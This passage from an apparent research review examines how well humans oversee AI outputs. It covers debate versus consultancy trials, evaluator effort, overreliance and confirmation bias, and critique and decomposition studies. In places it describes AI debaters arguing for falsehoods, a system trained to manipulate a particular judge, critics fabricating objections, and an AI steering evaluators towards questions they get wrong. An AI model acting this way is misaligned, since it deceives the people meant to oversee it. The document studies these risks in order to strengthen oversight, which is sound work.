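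Among the 92 people in the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who had a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The debate group's confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, which would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time. A third group of 89 read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is also not clearly better than guessing.

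### Combining several verdicts

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. After the fact, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result of any protocol they tried, but only two more groups were correct than with simple majority voting.

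Voting did about as well as would be expected if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. In the three conditions these judges came from, individuals were right about 59 percent of the time after the debate, so a majority of three would be right 63 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, three judges who are each right 88 percent of the time would reach 96 percent. Khan and colleagues had judges that accurate, and reached 95 to 98 percent by combining up to six verdicts weighted by confidence.

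Panels did much worse when most of their members shared a mistake. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups using weighted voting were right 86.1 percent of the time when most members began with the true general belief, but only 44.4 percent of the time when most began with the false one. Even the lower figure was a large improvement on the 19.4 percent those groups started with.

In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

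Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' data, accuracy was 61 percent overall and 74 percent among judges who were at least 75 percent confident. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, 65 percent of verdicts met the same threshold, and 94 percent of those were right. A designer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for more scrutiny. But Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88 percent of the time when they were at least 95 percent confident, so even very confident verdicts need some checking.

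### Why did the later experiments succeed?

The table sets the experiments side by side. The last two columns give the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Experiment | What judges saw of the source | Length | Comparison | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story, for 90 seconds | One argument each | 73.3 (quotations, no arguments) | 71.7 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story, for up to 5 minutes | Argument and rebuttal | 74.8 (quotations, no arguments) | 72.2 |
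| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | Judge decided | 74 (consultancy) | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | Three rounds | 78 (consultancy) | 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters' citations | Three rounds | 60.0 (consultancy) | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | Three rounds | 48.8 (consultancy) | 57.6 |

The results differ partly because the experiments made different comparisons. All four later experiments compared debate with consultancy, and debate came out about nine or ten points ahead. Parrish and colleagues instead tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen quotations, which is a harder test, and none of the later researchers repeated it with human judges. Khan and colleagues tried it with an AI judge, which was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The original negative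 finding may therefore still hold.

Information asymmetry also gives debate more room to help. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look things up, and were right about three quarters of the time before reading any arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges knew almost nothing at the start, and in 91 percent of debates they initially put the chances of each answer between 45 and 55 percent. Carro and colleagues' judges improved without any hidden text, so hiding the source isn't essential. But those judges knew little about the topics, and the debaters probably knew a lot.

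Quotations that judges could trust probably mattered a great deal in the story experiments. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81 percent of judges said they relied mostly on quotations. Removing the quotations and leaving only the arguments lowered an AI judge's accuracy.

The number of turns explains less than Parrish and colleagues had hoped. Their own second turn didn't help, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that AI judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. It also reports that debaters trained against an opponent led to better verdicts than a pair of trained consultants, even when the judge saw both in the same one-turn format. Competition can therefore improve what debaters say even if they never get to reply. Human judges may still want more turns,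 and 44 percent of those Khan and colleagues surveyed said more than three rounds would be useful.

Feedback can't explain the difference either, because the crowd workers in the first experiment also learned the right answer after each question. Selection and training may have contributed. The two experiments with the highest accuracy used competitive debaters and carefully chosen judges, while Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recruited members of the public. But those last two studies also used different questions, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the judges.

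Debater skill is the hardest factor to pin down. Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate with a version of GPT-4. In Khan and colleagues' first trial, debate beat consultancy with the same version and without any selection of persuasive arguments, so a newer model and such selection don't fully explain their success. The instructions, the fixed number of rounds, the questions and the judges all differed between the two projects. A designer can adopt the later protocol without knowing which change was responsible, but needs to know what to keep when altering it for a new task.

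### What an average leaves out

Judges' average accuracy in a trial depends on how often and how well the AI systems tried to mislead them. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy experiment, judges were right 60 percent of the time overall, but the detailed results work out at 84 percent when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. The average reflects a consultant that argues for a falsehood about half the time, so it is a poor guide to how judges would do against one that has learned to argue for whatever falsehood it can get accepted.

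Debate guards against this better because an opponent is always present, but the trials used debaters with fixed abilities on questions the researchers chose. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on one too soon. Khan and colleagues' debaters had been trained to be honest and often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so the researchers had to adjust the debaters' instructions to make this less common. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average performance, and that they did not test the worst claims a debater could steer towards. An AI system trained to manipulate a particular judge would be a much harder test.

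The questions are also easier than the ones oversight is meant for, since somebody must already know the answers. The answer to a question about a short story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can quote, but no single passage settles whether the tram line is worth its cost. Michael and colleagues warned that debate might behave differently on harder questions, on questions that require extensive specialist knowledge, and on political or ethical questions. Carro and colleagues wrote claims that required specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and they did not have experts check them.

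### Too many designs to try

A designer who varies only a few features soon has more protocols than anyone can test. Three argument lengths, three numbers of rounds, two ways of showing evidence, three panel sizes, and a choice of whether judges can ask questions make 108 combinations. A researcher needs about 1,200 judgments of each protocol to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between one that is right 84 percent of the time and one that is right 88 percent. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, enough to test about five designs, which took over a thousand hours.

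Researchers can use fewer judgments if they vary several features of a protocol at once, because each judgment then provides evidence about all of them. This works well only if the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others. Argument length and number of rounds probably interact, since an extra round of long arguments gives the judge much more to read than an extra round of short ones.

A protocol that works for AI judges may not work for people. Khan and colleagues used AI judges to narrow down their designs before involving people, and found signs that the two are persuaded by different debaters. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed results with AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

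Giving an AI judge a person's profile does little to help it predict that person's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants. These simulated judges were right in up to 78.5 percent of debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the real people, but agreed with them only 66 percent of the time. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 61 percent of the time. The simulations may still be useful as judges.

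In practice, researchers use small, informal theories of the judge to choose which designs to test. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds because they expected judges to stop too early, and limited the length of arguments because they had seen AI judges favour longer ones. This weakens the case for testing without any theory, since researchers can try only a few designs and need some idea of how judges go wrong to choose them.

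### Does a theory carry over any better?

A defender of testing can reply that a fitted theory may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Someone could estimate the figures in the checking model from debates about short stories, but an engineering survey takes longer to read and its errors are hidden in different ways. Using the old estimates for the survey would be just as risky as assuming that 88 percent accuracy carries over. The structure of a theory can also be wrong. For example, the model treats checks as all-or-nothing, which would be a mistake if judges skim. A trial of the protocol at least includes the effects of whatever the theory left out.

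This reply is right about the numbers, but a theory identifies which ones to measure again. Researchers can measure some of them even on questions that nobody can answer. They can't measure accuracy on those questions, but they can record how long a judge spends on each argument, whether she opens the evidence, and when she stops. If she spends ten seconds on the third round of an engineering debate, they have reason to doubt her verdict before anyone knows whether it is correct. They can also plant errors to estimate how often she catches them.

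A theory can also make a trial more informative. To keep judges from stopping after one round, Michael and colleagues suggested requiring another round or rewarding correct verdicts more. A designer who compared only accuracy would keep whichever worked better. But if judges stop early to save effort, they may just skim a compulsory extra round, while a larger reward should make them read more closely and continue for longer. Recording reading times alongside verdicts would test that explanation and both remedies in the same experiment.

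## Do evaluators fail because they are saving effort?

A judge may accept a false claim to save effort, but she may also not know enough to recognise the mistake, have believed the claim before she started, or be relying on a system that is usually right. A designer who adds a compulsory round of debate, or pays more for correct verdicts, is assuming that judges stop early to save effort. A model of effort helps the designer only with mistakes that come from saving effort.

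### Four causes of a wrong verdict

A single wrong verdict rarely reveals its cause, because the possible causes all lead the evaluator to agree with the AI. Changing the task should have different effects depending on the cause.

| Cause | Higher stakes | More time | Easier checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little effort | She checks more and catches more errors | Helps if a deadline was stopping her | Helps |
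| Too little knowledge | She checks more but still misses errors | Helps only if she can learn the subject in that time | Helps only if it supplies what she doesn't know |
| Prior belief | She looks harder, perhaps for support | May make the mistake worse | Helps if the evidence is hard to misread |
| Trust in the system | Helps only when the stakes are very high | Helps little, because she sees no need to use it | Helps a little, but learning the true error rate helps more |

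Raising the stakes is not enough to show why evaluators fail, because evaluators who fail for different reasons can all start checking when the stakes rise. In the earlier checking example, an evaluator who knows that the system is right 90 percent of the time starts checking once a caught error is worth more than 8.3 points. If she wrongly thinks it is right 98 percent of the time, she starts at about 42 points, but her checks then work just as well. If she knows so little that a check finds only one error in 20, she starts at 100 points and still misses 95 percent of the errors. An experimenter therefore has to record whether people checked, whether checking helped them, and whether they were right.

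An evaluator's prior belief about the answer is also easy to confuse with her trust in the source. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may form an opinion about the question based on her trust in the system, then interpret everything else she reads in light of that opinion.

### A task where only effort matters

The most direct test of the effort explanation dates from before most people had used a chatbot. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

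The other three causes could have had little effect in this task. Tracing a path through a maze takes no expertise, and participants had no opinion about the exit beforehand. To keep participants' trust in the AI steady, the researchers did not reveal its accuracy, and after the training rounds they stopped telling participants which answers were right.

Overreliance mostly changed as the effort explanation predicts:

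- People accepted more wrong suggestions in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10.
- Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided takes the most work. It made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the middle one.
- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more overreliance than a highlighted path. They were no better than giving no explanation.
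- In the largest mazes, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

Every wrong path crossed a wall. When the path was blue from that point on, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last study, participants could pay part of their earnings to see the AI's path. Out of 100 credits, they paid about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People were therefore willing to pay to save effort, as resource rationality assumes.

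This is good evidence that people weigh effort against reward when effort is the only obstacle. But anyone who followed the highlighted path would discover every wrong answer, whereas an explanation of a wrong legal answer can seem plausible at every step to someone who doesn't know the law.

### Does raising the stakes still work?

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when a person who is saving effort will accept an AI's answer instead of working it out herself:

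P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the evaluator would be right on her own. λ is the effort of working out the answer herself, γ is what she gains from a right answer, and β is what she loses from a wrong one. Suppose she would be right 80 percent of the time, avoiding the effort is worth 1 point to her, and she gains 5 points for a right answer and loses 5 for a wrong one. She will then accept the answer of any AI that is at least 70 percent accurate, even though she would be right more often than an AI below 80 percent. If the gains and losses are ten times larger, the AI has to be at least 79 percent accurate.

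Holstein and colleagues tested whether evaluators fail because they are saving effort by asking 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. Some participants earned a bonus for solving an image correctly on their own when the AI was unsure, and they relied less on wrong advice. A flat bonus for independent work on any image led people to pursue the bonus in ways that made them less accurate.

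Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. Compared with people who had no AI, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave them feedback, participants rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, up from 20 percent, as PsyPost reported in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because the payment and feedback came together, the increase could come from more effort or from learning that the assistant makes mistakes. Participants who trusted AI more also followed it more, which the effort explanation alone would not predict.

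Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always gave them the easy option of declining to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives percentages of all questions.

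| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, no money at stake | 32 | 2 |
| Declined, money at stake | 41 | 8 |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28 | 11 |
| Correct, money at stake | 27 | 16 |

Money made people ask for advice less often and narrowed the gap in accuracy from 17 points to 11. In the next experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, money narrowed the gap from 20 points to 13. About two thirds of the gap remained in both experiments.

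Misplaced trust explains what remained better than saving effort does. Leaving the answer blank takes less effort than asking the AI and copying its suggestion. In the third experiment, which used the same payments, participants who had AI advice and money at stake reported 74 percent confidence on average. Anyone who is 74 percent sure should answer, since she can expect to gain about 5 cents. But these participants were right only 17 percent of the time and lost about 6 cents per question.

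Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. This is too harsh, because the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong, so the participants' experience with chatbots elsewhere misled them. The result shows how trust earned on ordinary questions can be misplaced on unusual ones. The same danger arises when an AI system steers an evaluator towards questions she gets wrong.

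A smaller experiment found that higher stakes made overreliance worse. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 people diagnose an imaginary bone disease in pictures of creatures built from blocks. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The other read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90 percent. The high-stakes group took longer over each picture when they had AI advice, but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. People whose own first diagnosis was right were more likely to keep it the longer they thought, but only in the low-stakes group.

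Johnson suggests that the pictures left people unsure of their own judgment, and that pressure then made them defer. The AI's first six suggestions were all correct, which may also have built trust. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the study had 52 participants and paid a bonus that depended on the total score.

Together, the experiments suggest that higher stakes help most when people can work out the answer, as they can with a maze or logic puzzle but not with a forgotten detail of a film. The tasks and payments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern holds, paying evaluators more will help less and less as AI work moves beyond what they can follow.

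### Deferring to the AI on hard questions

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves, the situation scalable oversight must address. They first reanalysed the trial by Bowman and colleagues in which people chatting with an AI assistant did better than the assistant or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the assistant helped.

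Across 399 attempts at the exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each extra message was associated with 7 percent lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but not in a second task about long stories, where participants had five minutes and could rarely have known the answer already.

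Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This could raise their scores a lot without any real evaluation. If someone knows 40 percent of the answers, and knows which ones, and the assistant is right on 66 percent of the others, she will score about 80 percent without examining any of its claims. The strategy makes good use of her time, but it provides no oversight of the answers she doesn't know, and it stops helping once the assistant knows everything she does. The evidence that people used it is indirect, a correlation that would also appear if people sent more messages about questions they found hard, as they probably do.

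A preliminary experiment made the strategy harder to use. In it, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, or 75 percent, when the researchers asked it directly. People who talked to it scored 69 percent, or 73 percent if they had first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

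A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that 72 participants ended up right about the one question that the AI had got wrong. In 20 of these cases the AI gave the right answer during the conversation, but in 40 the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by probing. The overall scores imply that participants corrected about 38 percent of the AI's wrong answers and rejected about 18 percent of its right ones. Because the AI gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

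Half of the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no detectable difference. But the bonus is a weak test of whether stakes matter, because it depended on whether another AI could improve by imitating their questioning, not on whether their own answers were right.

### Twenty minutes of research

For the main study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each of them answered 48 questions in the same four subjects. For each question, they first gave a probability for every possible answer. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received six AI-written suggestions for what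 to look up. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers.

| Group | Average accuracy (percent) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75 | – |
| People who saw its answer | 74 | 4 |
| People who saw its answer and research suggestions | 73 | 6 |
| People without AI | 73 | 12 |

The suggestions didn't help, and in the first wave of participants those who received them did slightly worse. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

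More worryingly, researching a question made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

The researchers offered the 39 people in the second wave a $15 bonus for each correct answer, on top of a basic payment of $17.50 per question. They also told participants that they could spend longer than 20 minutes, but few did. Accuracy was 74 to 75 percent, and confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. This is not a clean test of the bonus, because the researchers also changed the instructions and did not assign people to the waves at random. Still, the result makes low pay an unlikely explanation for the increase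 in confidence.

### A sensible saving or a bias?

If only scores mattered, it would have been sensible for participants to defer to GPT-4. Copying all 48 of its answers would have given them 75 percent in a few minutes, while the research took about 16 hours and left them with 73 or 74. The small spread in their scores suggests that many of them mostly followed GPT-4, since anyone who copied every answer would have scored exactly 75. Scores varied much more among the ten people who worked without AI. Two scored only 50 and 58 percent, but another two scored 88 and 90, higher than anyone in the main study, so at least some people could find the answers.

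Saving effort doesn't explain the rise in confidence, because the participants did the research and it moved them further from the truth on questions GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They think participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

Alternatively, participants may have overestimated how well their research could expose a mistake. Someone who looks for an error and finds none can reasonably become more confident. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the AI is right, and that her research would expose an error 60 percent of the time. If she finds nothing, she should raise her confidence to 88 percent. But she should also find most of the errors, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75 to 35 percent.

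If her research exposes only one error in ten, and she knows this, finding nothing should raise her confidence only to 77 percent. Her average confidence in wrong answers would still fall slightly, to 69 percent. But if she believes she finds 60 percent of errors and actually finds 10 percent, her average confidence in wrong answers rises to 79 percent. Unless the 12 wrong answers happened to be unusually misleading, participants must have misjudged their evidence in this or some other way.

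The two explanations call for different remedies. Someone who overestimates her research should become more cautious when she learns how often people miss errors, while someone who reads evidence to fit the AI's answer may need to form her own view before she sees it. A researcher could test both remedies by telling some participants how often research like theirs fails, and by showing others the AI's answer only after they had finished their own research. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ten people who worked without AI, because they were few and the researchers did not assign them at random.

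Recchia and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to stronger protocols, such as multi-turn debates, or to expert judges. In the preliminary study, people who read arguments for both sides were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. This suggests that an opposing case can reduce the influence of the AI's answer, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the bug

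Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they interviewed 12 regular AI users and then ran an experiment with 36 programmers.

The interviews support the effort explanation. People said they checked less when a task mattered little, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well so far. One said that rushing led to lower-quality work, and another said they couldn't use AI output directly for important tasks. Some deliberately checked less, while others realised only afterwards that they had done so, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. People describing their own habits can make careless behaviour sound more deliberate than it was, so the experiment is a useful complement to the interviews.

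Each programmer completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied tests did not detect. The instructions had warned that passing those tests did not guarantee correct code. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the bug, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

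Programmers fixed the bug in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at these tasks. They did at least one check beyond the required tests in 65 of the attempts, so they rarely failed to check at all. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 43 failures.

| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No extra check | 6 |
| A general check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
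| A test for a different problem | 5 |
| A test that exposed the bug, but the programmer misread the result | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the bug but didn't fix it | 4 |

Lack of effort is a natural explanation for the first six failures. The next 23 are ambiguous, because a programmer might make a general check either to save effort or because she doesn't know what to test. In the other 14, programmers failed even though they had worked out a specific test or found the bug. Lack of effort could therefore be the main cause of anywhere from none to about two thirds of the failures.

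Knowledge mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed all the participants how their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51 percent of the hidden bugs, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but were better at recognising the bugs. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

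Trust seems to have played a part as well. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, but if larger studies confirm it, one correctly completed task may be enough to end an evaluator's suspicion.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmers also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A programmer who stops checking to save effort should know that she is taking a risk, but most of these programmers apparently didn't think they were taking one.

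### How much can a model of effort explain?

A model of effort explains failures that shrink when checking is easier or the reward is larger. It accounts well for the maze results and for what the interviewees said about unimportant tasks, and it probably accounts for part of the improvement on the logic puzzles. It also explains why someone would copy GPT-4's answers if she thought her own research wouldn't improve on them.

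The model can account for misplaced trust only if the designer separates the AI's actual accuracy from the evaluator's estimate of it, and her actual chance of finding an error from her estimate of that chance. The model can then describe an evaluator who responds sensibly to false beliefs, like the person who answered a film question because she was 74 percent sure. Researchers can measure these beliefs before the task by asking evaluators how often they think the AI is right and how many planted errors they expect to catch. This helps answer the objection that the model, made more flexible by these beliefs, could explain anything.

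The model can represent missing knowledge as a low chance of finding errors, but it can't predict which errors a particular person will fail to recognise. It also assumes that the evaluator reads the evidence correctly once she has it. Five attempts in the programming study ended with the bug visible in the programmer's own test results, which a model of effort doesn't explain. In the tram example, paying the evaluator more could help if she had skipped the works contract, but it would help much less if she had read it and thought that work on the northern span covered the whole bridge.

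## Do smaller questions and written critiques make judging easier?

Decomposition and critique could help with more than one cause of wrong verdicts. A critique of the tram report might point out that the works contract covers only the northern span, which would help an evaluator who had skipped the clause as well as one who had misread it. But both methods create work, because the evaluator has to work out the context of each piece, combine the answers, and deal with objections that turn out to be wrong.

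### How small errors and minutes add up

Suppose a designer splits a report into 20 pieces, and the evaluator judges each one correctly 98 percent of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she will get all 20 right only 67 percent of the time (0.98^20). With 100 pieces, this falls to 13 percent. To get all 20 right 95 percent of the time, she would need to judge each piece correctly 99.7 percent of the time.

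How much the evaluator's mistakes matter depends on how the designer uses her answers. Suppose the designer rejects a report whenever the evaluator faults any of its 20 pieces. If the evaluator catches 98 percent of false claims, a report with one false claim will fail at least 98 percent of the time. But if she also wrongly faults 2 percent of true claims, a third of flawless reports will fail too. A mistake or two hardly matters if the 20 pieces are separate studies of the same question and the conclusion needs only a clear majority of them.

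If three people judged each piece and their mistakes were unrelated, using the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all 20 right to 98 percent, but it would take three times as much human time.

The evaluator also needs some context for each piece. If she spends a minute working out what each piece is about, 20 pieces take up 20 minutes of an hour and leave her two minutes to judge each one. With 40 pieces she has 30 seconds for each, and with 60 she has no time left to judge.

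### How finely should a designer split a task?

A resource-rational model would weigh the effort of starting on each piece against the effort of keeping a large piece in mind. Suppose a report has L pages and the designer cuts it into n equal pieces. Starting on a piece takes s minutes. Judging a piece of m pages takes a·m² minutes, because the evaluator has to compare each part of it with every other part. The total time is:

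time = n·s + a·L²/n

This is smallest when n = L·√(a/s). The table shows the total in minutes for a 20-page report when a is 0.25.

| Pieces | One minute to start each | Four minutes to start each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 104 |
| 5 | 25 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 25 | 85 |

Judging the report is fastest in ten pieces if the evaluator needs one minute of context for each piece, and in five pieces if they need four minutes. In the four-minute case, judging it page by page takes more than twice as long as judging it in five pieces.

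The result assumes that judging time grows faster than length. If a piece twice as long takes exactly twice as long to judge, splitting it only adds the time needed to start judging each part. A designer would therefore have to measure how judging time grows with length before deciding where to split.

The formula also counts only time, but splitting a task can hide errors. The mistake in the tram report is a mismatch between page 61 and a survey. If one evaluator checks the report and another checks the surveys, neither will see the mismatch, because each set of pages is consistent on its own.

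Equal pieces are rarely the best choice. As with the stopping rule for thinking, an evaluator should split a piece again only if the expected improvement in her verdict is worth more than the extra effort. Comparing two load limits takes a second, so there is nothing to gain from dividing it further. But suppose she judges a passenger forecast correctly 80 percent of the time as a whole and 90 percent of the time in three parts, and a wrong verdict loses her 10 points. Splitting the forecast then gains her 1 point on average, so she should do it if she would accept the extra work for less than that.

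### Early experiments with decomposition and critique

The research nonprofit Ought ran some of the first experiments with people, starting in 2018. In one, programmers worked on a puzzle in relay. Each had about ten minutes and knew only what the previous ones had written down. If reading those notes takes four minutes, a programmer spends 40 percent of the time catching up. These exploratory trials illustrate the problem of context better than they measure the value of decomposition.

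In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. People could judge each step without having read the book. About 5 percent of the final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. One likely reason is that someone judging a single passage can't tell which details will matter later in the book.

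Critique had more encouraging early results in the summary experiments by Saunders and colleagues. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time. It caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

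False alarms matter more as the AI system under review improves. Suppose a critic objects to 90 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, about a third of its objections are justified, but if only 1 percent are wrong, one in 12 is. In the earlier checking example, a caught error was worth 10 points, and a check found 60 percent of errors and took effort worth 0.5 points. Checking an objection would then bring an expected 1.9 points in the first case but only 0.5 in the second, which leaves no net gain after the evaluator's effort. To keep her reading the objections, the developer would have to reduce the critic's false alarms roughly in step with the system's errors.

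Critics seem to invent problems more often in some subjects than in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study with AI judges, reports fabricated objections at rates of 0.8 to 1.7 percent on ARC, a set of reasoning questions, and 3.0 to 10.7 percent on competitive programming problems.

Training a critic to be convincing could make this worse. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post on the theory of debate, warns that an AI system trained only to argue against options could talk people out of almost anything. It proposes letting other systems object to the objections. The proposal assumes that every bad argument has a flaw that someone could explain.

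### Reviewing court cases in ten minutes

A recent experiment with law students gives better evidence on how assistance can help people check documents under time pressure. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4 percent had major defects that should have prevented it. A typical case had about 55 pages of documents.

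They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them review real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. A website divided each case into seven requirements, most of them with several parts. Half of the students also saw an AI system's verdict on each part, a short explanation, and quotations or tables that software had confirmed were in the documents. Because both groups saw the cases divided this way, the experiment tests the effect of the AI's verdicts, explanations and evidence, not the effect of dividing the cases.

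Students with AI help judged about 94 percent of the requirements correctly, compared with 88 percent for those without it. They also spent less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49. Their average confidence was about two points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The published rates for each requirement imply the following totals, based on 204 case reviews per group.

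| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Sound items wrongly faulted, out of 1,339 | about 145 | about 77 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false alarms. This is valuable in a court, where each false alarm delays a valid claim, but it is less impressive if the main concern is missed errors. Six of the eight extra defects the AI group caught concerned one requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint. The AI group missed one more defect in the debtor's address than the other group did. Worledge and colleagues caution that there were too few defects to conclude much from such differences.

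Help made the biggest difference when students had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy rose from 78 to 88 percent on the date of the last payment and from 86 to 95 percent on the size of the debt, and students spent about a third less time on both. Tracing who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and on that task neither the gain in accuracy nor the time saved was statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, which also follows from a model of effort.

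The students caught most of the AI system's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The system alone averaged about 93 percent, so human review added about one point, a difference that may be due to chance.

If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied, which would be dangerous in a real oversight protocol. The average case took less than six minutes even without AI, so this probably had little effect on the results. Under the court's usual four minutes, the default could matter a lot, because an overloaded reviewer would approve whatever she had not reached.

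### When a little fact-checking hurts

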